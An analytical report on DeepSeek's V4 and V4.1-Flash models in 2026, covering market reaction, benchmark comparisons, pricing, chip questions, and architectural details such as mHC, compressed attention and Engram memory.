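Nvidia's shares rose 4.3% on 24 April to a record close of $208.27, which made the company worth $5.06 trillion. Financial News' *Nvidia Hits Record High Again, Reclaims $5 Trillion Market Cap* (2026) attributed the rise to surprisingly good results from Intel. The gain therefore doesn't mean that investors liked V4. The release could even have had a small negative effect on the shares, but nothing like the 17% fall of January 2025.

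That fall came a week after R1's release, so the first day's prices aren't enough to judge the market's reaction to V4. On the following Monday, 27 April, a Reuters story carried by BusinessWorld still described the reaction as subdued, and the South Korean and Taiwanese stock markets reached new highs. None of these reactions came near a 10% fall in Nvidia's shares, the threshold for a comparable shock. Lea and Lyu's suggestion that the model could upend the sector failed that test.

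In Hong Kong, shares in SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, rose 10%, while those of two DeepSeek competitors, MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas (the listed name of Zhipu), each fell more than 9%, according to Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*. Techzine had expected volatility, and there was some, mostly among Chinese companies.

The lack of surprise probably explains much of the difference. *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption* (Gard, 2025) reported that investors hastily revised their assumptions about AI in January 2025. They had no need to do so again when V4 came out. Su, the Omdia analyst who had been certain that DeepSeek would use mHC, told Reuters that V4 "followed a rather predictable path" and that share prices already reflected the expectation of new competitors.

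Others had expected this. In January, Zhang doubted that a release around the holiday would stun the world. According to LongPort, the brokerage Nomura forecast on 10 February that V4 would not repeat the shock of 2025. Both had a February launch in mind, but their reasoning didn't depend on the month, and the April launch supports it.

### How good V4 was

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* placed V4-Pro slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning, and estimated that it trailed the best models by about three to six months. Companies rarely publish such an estimate about their own flagship. The report also rated V4-Pro level with two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, on public tests of agents.

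CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a larger gap of about eight months. It judged V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, but also the most capable Chinese model it had tested. The table shows some of its results as percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
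| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |

V4-Pro nearly matches Opus 4.6 on the first two tests, which have public questions, but does much worse on the other three. CAISI combined each model's results into a single score, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time.

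CAISI is a US government body assessing a Chinese model, but it chose its tests before it saw the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own figure on GPQA-Diamond, so neither biased test selection nor a badly configured model is likely to explain the gap. The estimates differ partly because DeepSeek's three to six months refers to standard reasoning tests, while CAISI included security work and unpublished software tasks, where V4-Pro was weaker. CAISI's eight months is probably the better estimate of the overall gap. Even DeepSeek's figure puts V4 behind the leaders, whereas R1 had seemed to match OpenAI's o1.

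V4 didn't clearly lead in China either. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) gave V4-Pro 52 points on its index of general ability, ten more than V3.2 but two fewer than Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 had 60. Within a week, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro pushed V4-Pro to third among models that anyone can download, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). But V4-Pro led those models on GDPval-AA, a test of realistic office work, with 1,554 points to 1,535 for GLM-5.1. On another test, when V4-Pro didn't produce the right answer, it gave a wrong one 94% of the time instead of declining to answer.

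A year earlier, R1 had been the leading downloadable reasoning model on the same firm's index. DeepSeek's models had improved a great deal since, but several other Chinese companies had caught up. Trivium China's *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) concluded that V4 had "landed flat".

### What V4 cost to use

People who thought V4 was important usually pointed to its price. By Gordon's figures, DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25 for their leading models. V4-Flash cost $0.28.

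The saving on a whole job was smaller than the token prices suggest, because V4-Pro produces so much output. Artificial Analysis spent $1,071 running its full set of tests on V4-Pro, which generated 190 million output tokens. The same tests cost $4,811 with Claude Opus 4.7, about four and a half times as much, although its token prices were seven times as high. They cost $948 with Kimi K2.6, $544 with GLM-5.1 and $71 with DeepSeek's V3.2. V4-Pro was cheap by American standards, but it was one of the more expensive Chinese models and cost 15 times as much to test as its predecessor. V4-Flash, which scored 47 points and cost $113 to test, was better value.

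CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it considered similar in both ability and price. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, but the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, which is too mixed to call V4 a revolution in cost relative to that model.

V4's prices started a price war in China, though the model hadn't upended the global sector. In May, DeepSeek made a temporary 75% discount on V4-Pro permanent, according to Digital Pakistan's *DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped 75% price cut permanently*, which cited Reuters. Xiaomi was among the companies that responded. It cut the price of MiMo-V2.5 by as much as 99%, according to Chang in *DeepSeek V4 forces rivals to slash prices, rattling China’s cloud providers*, and that model's use on OpenRouter, an American marketplace for models, grew more than tenfold in a week.

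### Huawei's chips

The other argument for V4's importance was that it ran on Chinese chips. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that investors had already absorbed the "wow factor" in 2025. He thought the important question now was whether China could keep advancing with its own chips despite US export restrictions. Trivium China was disappointed with the model but thought DeepSeek had shown other Chinese laboratories how to work with limited computing power and move away from Nvidia. Weijin's newsletter essay *DeepSeek-V4: A Need for Reassessment* made a similar case and compared DeepSeek to Android, which spread widely without being the most advanced system.

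Press accounts of V4's chips varied widely. Before the release, The Decoder's *Deepseek v4 will reportedly run entirely on Huawei chips* summarized The Information's report. Quartz's *DeepSeek is back with a new open-source AI model* (2026) described V4 as built on Chinese chips, and Gordon wrote that DeepSeek said it had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend processors.

DeepSeek's documents show that it made an important part of V4's software work on Huawei's Ascend processors, but they don't show that it trained V4 on them. The technical report describes a way of running a model's experts in which chips exchange data and calculate at the same time. DeepSeek tested this on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, and found that it made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times faster. The code it published is for Nvidia's chips, and the model card names no chip under required hardware.

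Huawei's engineers also said the company had adapted its whole line of Ascend SuperNode computers for V4 inference, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*. V4 doesn't need these computers, though, since CAISI ran it on Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips.

Before the release, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Reuters couldn't learn how the official knew. The claim agrees with The Information's December report of smuggled Blackwell chips, but that report also relied on unnamed sources. If AI Central was right that Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Ascend chips, Zhipu has a better claim to the achievement that some reporters credited to DeepSeek.

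Running a model on Chinese chips still matters, because serving a popular model's users takes far more chips than one company needs for a training run. The Information reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips to prepare for V4. That demand would explain why SMIC's shares rose on the day of the release. For this reason, V4 probably mattered more than its test scores suggest, though mostly to Huawei and its customers.

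### The official V4-Pro, 13 August 2026

DeepSeek updated the smaller model, V4-Flash, first, at the end of July. The new version scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's index, according to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, compared with 44 for the V4-Pro preview and 40 for the April version of V4-Flash. Both older models scored lower than they had in April because the index had changed. For two weeks, the cheaper V4-Flash scored higher than V4-Pro, though Moonshot's new Kimi K3 was well ahead of both at 57.

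The official V4-Pro followed on 13 August, 111 days after the preview. DeepSeek (2026) emphasized its better performance as an agent and let users choose how much effort it put into reasoning. The model scored 53, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026), behind Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and the leading American models.

DeepSeek raised its prices at the same time and began charging twice as much during Beijing working hours as at other times. The table gives V4-Pro's prices in yuan per million tokens. Cached input is text that DeepSeek's servers have recently processed and can reuse.

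| | Full price, May | Discounted price, May to August | New peak price | New off-peak price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Other input | 12 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Output | 24 | 6 | 27 | 13.5 |

Caixin's headline figure, a rise of 1,100%, applies only to cached input at peak hours. The peak price of output rose by 350%, to slightly above the full price from May. For output and uncached input, DeepSeek was mainly withdrawing the discount it had called permanent about three months earlier. When V4 launched in April, DeepSeek expected prices to fall as Huawei made more chips. Higher charges at peak hours suggest that it was short of computing power, which weakens the argument that Chinese chips had already made V4 cheap to run.

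A Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026), described DeepSeek as trying to regain ground from Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance. The company had raised outside money for the first time in June, about $7.4 billion, and by July it was planning another round that would value it at about $74 billion, up from a reported $20 billion in April. Investors evidently hadn't taken V4's quiet reception as a sign of failure. DeepSeek planned to at least double its staff and was hiring engineers to design its own chip.

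## What V4 took from the mHC paper and what it did not

Forecasters who expected mHC in DeepSeek's next flagship were right. V4 has four residual streams, and DeepSeek keeps their mixing matrices very nearly doubly stochastic, as in the paper. In January, Su had called mHC's inclusion definite, and Sun had thought mHC could become the basis of V4. But mHC plays a supporting role in V4, whose main selling point is efficient handling of very long texts. Nobody has measured how much mHC improved a model of that size.

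### The same settings in a much larger model

*DeepSeek-V4* describes mHC with the same formulas as Xie and colleagues, including the limits on the read-in and write-out weights, and only the model size differs.

| | Largest model in the mHC paper | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual streams | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sinkhorn-Knopp rounds | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total parameters | 27 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
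| Parameters used per token | 4.14 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Layers | 30 | 43 | 61 |
| Numbers in each stream | 2,560 | 4,096 | 7,168 |
| Training tokens | 262 billion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Longest text in training | 4,096 tokens | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |

V4-Pro has about 59 times as many parameters as the paper's largest model and took roughly 1,500 times as much computation to train, estimated by multiplying the parameters used per token by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek had already made a larger jump in parameters when it moved its load-balancing method from a 3-billion-parameter test model to V3. The lack of a published test at full size was therefore never much reason to doubt that DeepSeek would use mHC.

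The constraint matters more in V4-Pro because the model has more layers. It has 122 residual connections, two per layer, while the 27B model had 60. Unrestricted Hyper-Connections amplified the signal by a factor of up to 3,000 across those 60 connections. At the same average rate, 122 connections would amplify it by a factor of about 12 million. A real model wouldn't amplify so evenly, but DeepSeek reports that training many stacked layers with unrestricted Hyper-Connections often became numerically unstable.

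DeepSeek reports the same 6.7% overhead for V4 as in the mHC paper and explains the figure a little better. It applies to the main phase of each training step, in which the chips exchange data while alternating forward and backward passes. The V4 report introduces mHC's overheads as increases over conventional residual connections. This supports the natural reading, that the 6.7% is also measured against those connections, over Yang and Gao's reading that it is measured against HC. DeepSeek limited the overhead with the same software changes as in the mHC paper.

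Outsiders have measured a larger slowdown from mHC. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report that mHC increased training time by 7% to 27% with their own efficient software, although it added less than 1% to the arithmetic. Most of them work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University or at Dots Studio, the AI laboratory of the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu.

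### Two new kinds of attention

The full title of V4's technical report includes the phrase "Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence", and most of the efficiency comes from attention. As a model reads, it stores information about every earlier token in the key-value cache. At a million tokens, the cache uses a great deal of memory, and consulting it accounts for most of the computation. V4 shrinks the cache with two kinds of attention layer, which alternate after the first two layers.

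Compressed Sparse Attention merges the stored entries for every four tokens into one. The indexer from V3.2 then scores the merged entries, and the model attends only to the highest-scoring 1,024 in V4-Pro or 512 in V4-Flash. A million tokens produce 250,000 merged entries, so V4-Pro attends to about 0.4% of them. Yuan and colleagues had described compression and selection in February 2025, and DeepSeek had published the indexer with V3.2-Exp that September, but the combination was new.

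Heavily Compressed Attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to attend to all of them without an indexer. DeepSeek had not published this design before, though one branch of Yuan and colleagues' method also attended to summaries of whole blocks. Both kinds of layer keep separate, uncompressed entries for the 128 most recent tokens, which usually matter most. Lockwood's technical notes on the model, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, describe both mechanisms as novel.

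With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache, even though it uses 49 billion parameters per token compared with V3.2's 37 billion. V4-Flash needs 10% as much computation and 7% as much cache. These are DeepSeek's estimates, and V3.2 could not actually process a million tokens because its limit is 128,000. Part of the saving also comes from using less precise numbers for storage and calculation. None of it comes from mHC, which slightly increases the computation.

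### The optimizer and post-training

DeepSeek trained most of V4 with Muon, an optimizer that outside researchers introduced in 2024. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters. The usual one, AdamW, scales the change to each parameter separately, while Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a unit and evens out the change so that no single direction dominates. DeepSeek chose Muon for faster and more stable training but kept AdamW for a few parts, including some of mHC's small scaling factors.

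For tasks that no program can check, such as writing an essay, V4 judges its own answers in writing against a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves its answering and judging together. This replaces the separate reward model that DeepSeek used to train to give each answer a single number. Liu and colleagues had described a judge trained by reinforcement learning in April 2025, but theirs was a separate model, and the passage in the V4 report cites no earlier paper. Although some reporters mistook their paper for a sign of R2, it was a fair guide to how DeepSeek would train V4 a year later.

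The last stage of post-training was also new to DeepSeek's flagships. The company trained more than ten specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single new model to match their predictions on text the new model had written. This method, called on-policy distillation, replaced the mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used for V3.2.

| Part of V4 | Earlier publication | What was new in V4 |
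|---|---|---|
| mHC | Xie and colleagues, December 2025 | Only the scale |
| Compressed Sparse Attention | Yuan and colleagues, February 2025, and V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | Indexer applied to compressed entries |
| Heavily Compressed Attention | None, apart from a similar branch in Yuan and colleagues' design | The mechanism |
| Muon | Outside researchers, 2024 | Two extra steps for precision |
| Generative reward model | Liu and colleagues, April 2025, and the V3.2 report | One network as writer and judge |
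| On-policy distillation | Outside researchers, 2024 and 2025 | First use in a DeepSeek flagship |

### A supporting part

Someone who read the mHC paper in January as a preview of V4 would have expected a somewhat better base model, but would have had no reason to expect a million-token context, since Xie and colleagues trained every test model on texts of 4,096 tokens. The V4 report's abstract lists mHC second, after the attention design. Its conclusion attributes the model's efficiency on long texts to the two kinds of attention and doesn't mention mHC.

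V3.2-Exp and the MODEL1 code were better clues to V4's main selling point than the mHC paper was. Both pointed to changes in attention, which is where V4's efficiency gains come from.

mHC still matters, even as a supporting part. A model that handles long texts efficiently also has to perform well, and DeepSeek presents mHC as a way to make the model stronger, not more efficient. Some January stories wrongly treated mHC as the central part of the next flagship or the source of its efficiency.

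### Engram's absence

Many people had also expected V4 to include Engram, the lookup memory from DeepSeek's January paper. The cloud provider GMI Cloud read the mHC, Engram and V3.2 papers as one blueprint for V4. After several predicted release dates had passed, Tech Jack Solutions called the Engram paper the clearest public signal yet of V4's intended architecture. In a guide published before the release, Digital Applied listed Engram among V4's innovations, but it also wrongly said that mHC stood for "Modified Hopfield Continuum".

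V4 does not have Engram. DeepSeek's model card lists three innovations: hybrid attention, mHC and Muon. The technical report cites the Engram paper only in its closing section, as an example of the "more sparse embedding modules" that DeepSeek wants to explore.

Some web pages still get this wrong. Huang's newsletter analysis of V4 says the model has an Engram module that separates factual memory from reasoning. yayajjiang also includes Engram in V4's design in *DeepSeek-V4 Technical Report*, an online summary with the same name as the document it covers. Both writers probably repeated pre-release expectations. memU's *DeepSeek V4 Engram Memory* (2026) is more reliable because the company corrected it. The first version, from February, said V4 would ship with Engram, and the current one notes that the model card doesn't mention it.

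The mistaken forecast was reasonable in January. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) called this kind of memory "an indispensable modeling primitive for next-generation sparse models", a bolder claim than any Xie and colleagues made about mHC. Liang was the last author of both papers. But Cheng and colleagues also described their design as a preliminary exploration, while Xie and colleagues mentioned large-scale in-house training.

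In the Engram paper, the methods that DeepSeek's researchers took for granted in their test models were a better guide to V4 than the one they proposed. Unless they noted otherwise, Cheng and colleagues built their models with mHC and four streams, and they trained the four main ones with Muon. V4 has both mHC and Muon.

Including one hit and one miss from these two papers, four of DeepSeek's seven general method papers had, by April 2026, described something that the next flagship used as published, again taking V3.2 as the test for the 2025 papers. That is 57%, or 36% (four of 11) with the specialist papers included, the same percentages as in the forecast based on the earlier papers. V4 left out Engram, but DeepSeek built a 196-billion-parameter version of it into V4.1-Flash in September, according to the software company Helix.

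### The instability that remained

Xie and colleagues presented mHC as a fix for unstable training, and yayajjiang credits it with keeping V4-Pro stable. But V4's training was still unstable. DeepSeek reports loss spikes, sudden jumps in the model's prediction error, that returned even after engineers restarted from an earlier saved copy.

They traced the spikes to outliers, or abnormally large values, in the expert layers. The router that assigns tokens to experts seemed to make the outliers worse, in what DeepSeek calls a vicious cycle. The engineers found two remedies:

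- **Anticipatory Routing** loosens the link between the router and the rest of the model. The current model processes the tokens, but it uses expert assignments that a slightly older copy worked out in advance for the same data. This makes training about 20% slower, so the software switches it on only after a spike, rewinds a short way, and later returns to normal training. DeepSeek describes the total cost as negligible.
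- **SwiGLU clamping** limits the values inside each expert. An expert multiplies two internal signals together, so the result can be enormous when both are large. DeepSeek kept one signal between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10, which means that no product can be larger than 100. It used this limit throughout the training of both models.

DeepSeek admits that it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works.

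The loss spikes are consistent with the mHC paper. mHC limits how much the mixing matrices can amplify the signal between layers, but the outliers arose inside the layers, and each layer adds its output to the streams regardless of the matrices. An ordinary residual network has no mixing matrices, so it never had the problem that mHC fixes. At most, mHC could make a four-stream model about as stable as an ordinary one, and ordinary mixture-of-experts models have loss spikes too.

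### How much mHC added to V4

DeepSeek did not publish a test that isolates mHC's effect in V4. The closest comparison in the technical report is between the base models of V4-Flash and V3.2. V4-Flash scores higher on most tests, including MMLU-Pro (68.3 against 65.5), with about a third as many active parameters. It does worse on BigCodeBench, a programming test (56.8 against 63.9). Besides mHC, V4-Flash had a new attention mechanism, a new optimizer, better data and about twice as many training tokens, any of which could explain its higher scores.

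A proper test would require training V4-Flash again on the same 32 trillion tokens with ordinary residual connections. That would cost about as much as the original training, so it isn't suspicious that DeepSeek hasn't reported one.

*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by Huawei researchers, comes closest to testing mHC at full size. The researchers switched off parts of mHC in the V4-Flash that DeepSeek released at the end of July, without retraining the model. The last column is the average score on six benchmarks.

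| Change to V4-Flash | Perplexity | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.16 | 84.2 |
| No mixing in the last 21 layers | 11.37 | 84.3 |
| No mixing in any layer | 15.88 | 80.9 |
| Fixed average mixing in the first 22 layers | 11.18 | 84.0 |

V4-Flash relies on mixing between streams almost entirely in the first half of the model. The matrices fit this pattern, since Zhao and colleagues' measurements imply that about 9% of each new stream comes from the other streams at each step in the first 22 layers, compared with about 2% in the remaining layers. Calculating fresh mixing weights for every token also adds little, because fixed averages in the early layers work almost as well.

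The streams hold different information, but a typical layer draws mainly on two of them. When the researchers let each layer write to only its two most heavily weighted streams, the score on school mathematics fell from 95.8% to 58.2%. With three streams, it fell only to 94.8%.

The 42% rise in perplexity doesn't measure what mHC added, because V4-Flash learned to depend on mixing during training. A model trained without mixing would have learned another way to do the same work, and finding out how good it would be requires training one.

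Zhang and colleagues did this with smaller models, which had 15 billion parameters and used 1 billion per token. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

| Connection | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One stream (ordinary residual) | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Four streams, no mixing | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| Four streams, mHC | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Four streams, unrestricted mixing | 1.657 | 56.2 |

Four streams are clearly better than one, but mHC's mixing adds no measurable benefit. At 30 billion parameters, a simplified design without mixing did about as well as mHC, as it had in the *cmHC* experiments on much smaller models. Unrestricted mixing gave the best results at this size, but it brings back the risk of amplification.

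The two studies are compatible. V4-Flash depends on its mixing because it was trained with it, but a version trained without mixing might have been just as good. If the results at 15 and 30 billion parameters hold for V4, the model benefited from having four streams, which was ByteDance's idea, but very little from the constrained mixing that DeepSeek added. This is a best guess, because V4-Pro has more than 50 times as many parameters as Zhang and colleagues' larger models and twice the depth of DeepSeek's own 27B model.

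Other companies seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. According to Zhao and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4-preview has four streams without mixing, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has four branches but combines them differently. Su predicted in January that rivals would develop their own versions, and by September they had released models that used them.

DeepSeek's adoption of mHC is still some evidence that it helps. The company's engineers had results that outsiders haven't seen, and they accepted a 6.7% overhead in their most expensive training run. But correctly predicting that V4 would use mHC did not show that mHC would make V4 much better.

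### Did DeepSeek adopt mHC before publishing it?

DeepSeek has not said when it chose mHC for V4. Judging from indirect evidence, it had probably done so by the time the paper came out on 31 December 2025.

The Engram paper provides the best evidence that at least one team at DeepSeek was treating mHC as a standard component before the mHC paper came out. Cheng and colleagues used mHC in their ordinary comparison models as well as in the ones with Engram, and they designed Engram to work separately with each of mHC's four streams. Their four main models had up to 39.5 billion parameters, and each trained on 262 billion tokens. The Engram paper appeared less than two weeks after the mHC paper, and the researchers could hardly have designed, trained and written up all this in that time. DeepSeek may have revised the paper since January, but it is unlikely to have repeated so many experiments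 with a different kind of connection.

V4's reported progress in January supports the same conclusion. CGTN reported on 10 January that employees had already compared V4 with rival models in internal tests. If that was true, a trained version existed within ten days of the mHC paper, and DeepSeek must have settled its basic design some time earlier. The technical report says the company introduced sparse attention partway through pre-training but describes no such switch for mHC, so V4 probably had mHC from the start. However, this argument relies on anonymous sources, and the employees could have been testing an early version with a different design.

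The matching 6.7% figures are weaker evidence. The overhead depends on a model's shape and the software, so two separate measurements would be unlikely to agree to a tenth of a percentage point. The large in-house run in the mHC paper may have been an early V4 or a very similar model. But DeepSeek could also have copied the old figure into the new report, which refers readers to the mHC paper for engineering details.

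The main reason to doubt that DeepSeek had already chosen mHC for V4 when it published the paper is that researchers can experiment with a method for months before anyone commits a flagship model to it. DeepSeek had built a 27-billion-parameter model with Native Sparse Attention, for example, but V3.2 used a different method. Allowing for this, the chance that DeepSeek had already chosen mHC is perhaps 85%.

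If DeepSeek had already chosen mHC for V4 when Xie and colleagues published the paper, readers who took it as a sign of V4's architecture were relying on a company decision, not just a research team's hopes. The paper would still be a poor guide to V4's release date, because a company can publish a method at any time after choosing it. DeepSeek could as easily have published mHC in the autumn of 2025, or in April with V4.

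## V4.1-Flash and the second January paper, September to December 2026

DeepSeek first released a model with Engram, the lookup memory that many people had expected in V4, on 10 September 2026. That model, V4.1-Flash, has 196 billion Engram parameters beside a backbone of 552 billion. Cheng and colleagues had posted the Engram paper 241 days earlier, on 12 January. People who predicted then that DeepSeek would use Engram were right, though not if they expected it in V4. V4.1-Flash also has a revised form of mHC, which is the best evidence so far of what DeepSeek's engineers disliked about the original.

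### How Engram looks things up

A language model normally cannot look up a familiar phrase, so it has to work out the meaning each time. In an example that Cheng and colleagues reproduce from earlier research, a model takes six layers to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales". It treats "Wales" as a country in the first few layers, then recognizes a royal title, and identifies the person only in the sixth layer.

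Engram stores information about short sequences of tokens in a large table and feeds it into the model at one or two layers:

1. The software merges tokens that mean the same thing, such as "Apple" and "apple". This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. At each position, it takes the last two tokens and the last three. At the word "Wales" these might be "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
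3. A hash function, which is a fixed formula that turns any input into a number, assigns each sequence to a row of the table.
4. The model compares the retrieved rows with what it has already worked out about the text, and decides how much of them to use.
5. It adds the result to the residual streams.

The table can't have a row for every sequence, because even the reduced vocabulary allows about 960 trillion combinations of three tokens. Unrelated sequences therefore sometimes share a row. Cheng and colleagues use eight hash functions, each with its own table, so that two sequences that share a row in one table will rarely share a row in all eight.

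Step 4 protects the model from the remaining collisions and from phrases with more than one meaning. It multiplies the memory by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate:

*α* = σ(*h* · *k* / √*d*)

Here *h* is the model's current state, *k* is the retrieved memory after a learned transformation, *d* is the number of values in each, and σ is the sigmoid function. The model first rescales *h* and *k* to a standard size. The gate opens when they point in similar directions and closes when they conflict. In a trained model, the gates opened widely at the ends of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way". With mHC, each of the four streams has its own gate.

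### Why the table can stay out of GPU memory

A bigger table adds almost no computation, because the model reads the same number of rows for each token whatever the table's size. Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model also adds little computation, but the experts normally have to sit in GPU memory, which is fast, expensive and scarce. The router picks experts using the model's state at that layer, so the software can't identify which ones it needs until the layer runs.

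The text alone determines which rows of Engram's table are needed, so the software can identify them as soon as it has the tokens. It can therefore keep the table in the server's ordinary memory and copy those rows to the GPU while the GPU computes earlier layers.

Cheng and colleagues tested this by attaching a 100-billion-parameter table to two small models on an Nvidia H800. Even at one byte per parameter, the table takes 100 gigabytes, more than the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. With the whole table in ordinary memory, the 4-billion-parameter model generated text 1.9% more slowly than it did without Engram, and the 8-billion-parameter model 2.8% more slowly.

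### The 27-billion-parameter comparison

Parameters given to the table could have gone to experts instead, so a fair test has to keep the total fixed. In models of about 6 billion and 10 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues moved different shares of the idle parameters (those a given token doesn't use) from experts to Engram. Moving 20 to 25% worked best, and the benefit was gone by about 60%.

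They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts to choose from in each layer, and the other had 55 experts and a 5.7-billion-parameter Engram table. Both used 3.8 billion parameters per token. A third model kept the 55 experts but had a larger table, which brought its total to 39.5 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | What it tests | No Engram, 27B | Engram, 27B | Engram, 40B |
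|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Broad knowledge | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA | Factual recall | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | Recall of obscure facts | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| DROP | Reading with arithmetic | 55.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

The 27B Engram model outscored the ordinary model on all 27 benchmarks in the paper. Although Engram is a memory, it improved reasoning more than factual recall. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the table saves the early layers from having to recognize phrases, which leaves more layers for other work. They found that the Engram model's fifth layer was most similar to roughly the twelfth layer of the ordinary model. The Engram model was also better at finding items scattered through long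 texts, scoring 97.0 against 84.2 on one test.

The table does hold facts, though. When the researchers switched it off after training, the model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 93% of its score on a reading test. The small gain on TriviaQA would make sense if the table mostly took over facts that the experts would otherwise have stored.

### Engram in V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek followed the paper closely. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has Engram in its second and fifteenth layers, the same positions as in the 27B test model. Engram takes up about 27% of the idle parameters, just above the range that had worked best in the small models. It has 48 tables, each with about 16 million rows of 256 numbers. For each token, the model reads one row from each table, or 12,288 numbers out of 196 billion.

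The changes were small, and Cheng and colleagues had hinted at two of them. DeepSeek dropped a filter that blended the memories of neighboring positions, which the researchers had found made little difference. It added four-token sequences, which had slightly hurt results with a 1.6-billion-parameter memory but which the researchers thought might help a larger one. It also replaced Adam, the optimizer they had used for the table, with one that needs less memory during training.

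When serving users, DeepSeek can fetch the rows from ordinary memory, as the paper proposed. When the model generates text for reinforcement learning, DeepSeek keeps the tables on the GPUs, because ordinary memory was running short during that work. How much GPU memory Engram saves therefore depends on what else the servers are doing.

DeepSeek didn't publish a version of V4.1-Flash without Engram, so Engram's contribution is unknown. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, the base model scored 42.3, compared with 30.1 for V4-Flash and 55.2 for V4-Pro. Engram may explain some of the gain over V4-Flash, but V4.1-Flash also has a backbone nearly twice as large and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. Cheng, Guan and colleagues, who are outside DeepSeek, argue in *Memory Grafting* that learning large tables like Engram's from scratch is expensive and sometimes ineffective.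 They propose filling the tables with the stored states of an existing model.

### Used eventually, or used next

DeepSeek did eventually use Engram, but not in its next flagship. Much of the January 2026 coverage didn't distinguish between whether DeepSeek would ever use a technique and whether its next flagship would. This made no difference for mHC, because the next flagship used it.

Engram took eight calendar months to reach a released model, and mHC took four. Eight months is not slow for DeepSeek, since two of its 2024 techniques took 11 months to reach V3 or R1. Engram missed V4 because V4 came out during those eight months.

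DeepSeek hasn't explained why it left Engram out, but the most likely reason is the training schedule. Pre-training a model the size of V4-Pro takes months, and DeepSeek was reportedly already testing a version of V4 in early January. Adding a very large new component partway through would have been risky, so any technique that wasn't ready when the run began had to wait for the next one. Outsiders couldn't see the schedule, but only the mHC paper had mentioned large in-house training runs.

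Counting Engram, DeepSeek has used the techniques from five of its seven general method papers in a later model, in nearly their published form, and four of them reached the next flagship. A forecast that DeepSeek will eventually use a technique is more likely to be right than a forecast that the next flagship will use it, partly because the first has no deadline and can't be proved wrong, so it deserves credit only if it names a model or a date.

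DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash from scratch with a different arrangement of layers, so it wasn't an update in the sense that V3.1 had been. Someone who had predicted Engram in V4 might still claim a late success, because the name V4.1 sounds like an update.

### Single-Pass mHC

In the original mHC, the model computes the read-in weights, *r*ₗ, from the streams, *X*ₗ, and then uses them to blend the streams into the layer's input, *r*ₗ*X*ₗ. The chip has to read the streams twice, because it needs every number in them to calculate *r*ₗ and can't start blending until it has *r*ₗ.

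Single-Pass mHC keeps the rest of the update rule but uses the read-in weights from one step earlier, so the layer's input becomes *r*ₗ₋₁*X*ₗ.

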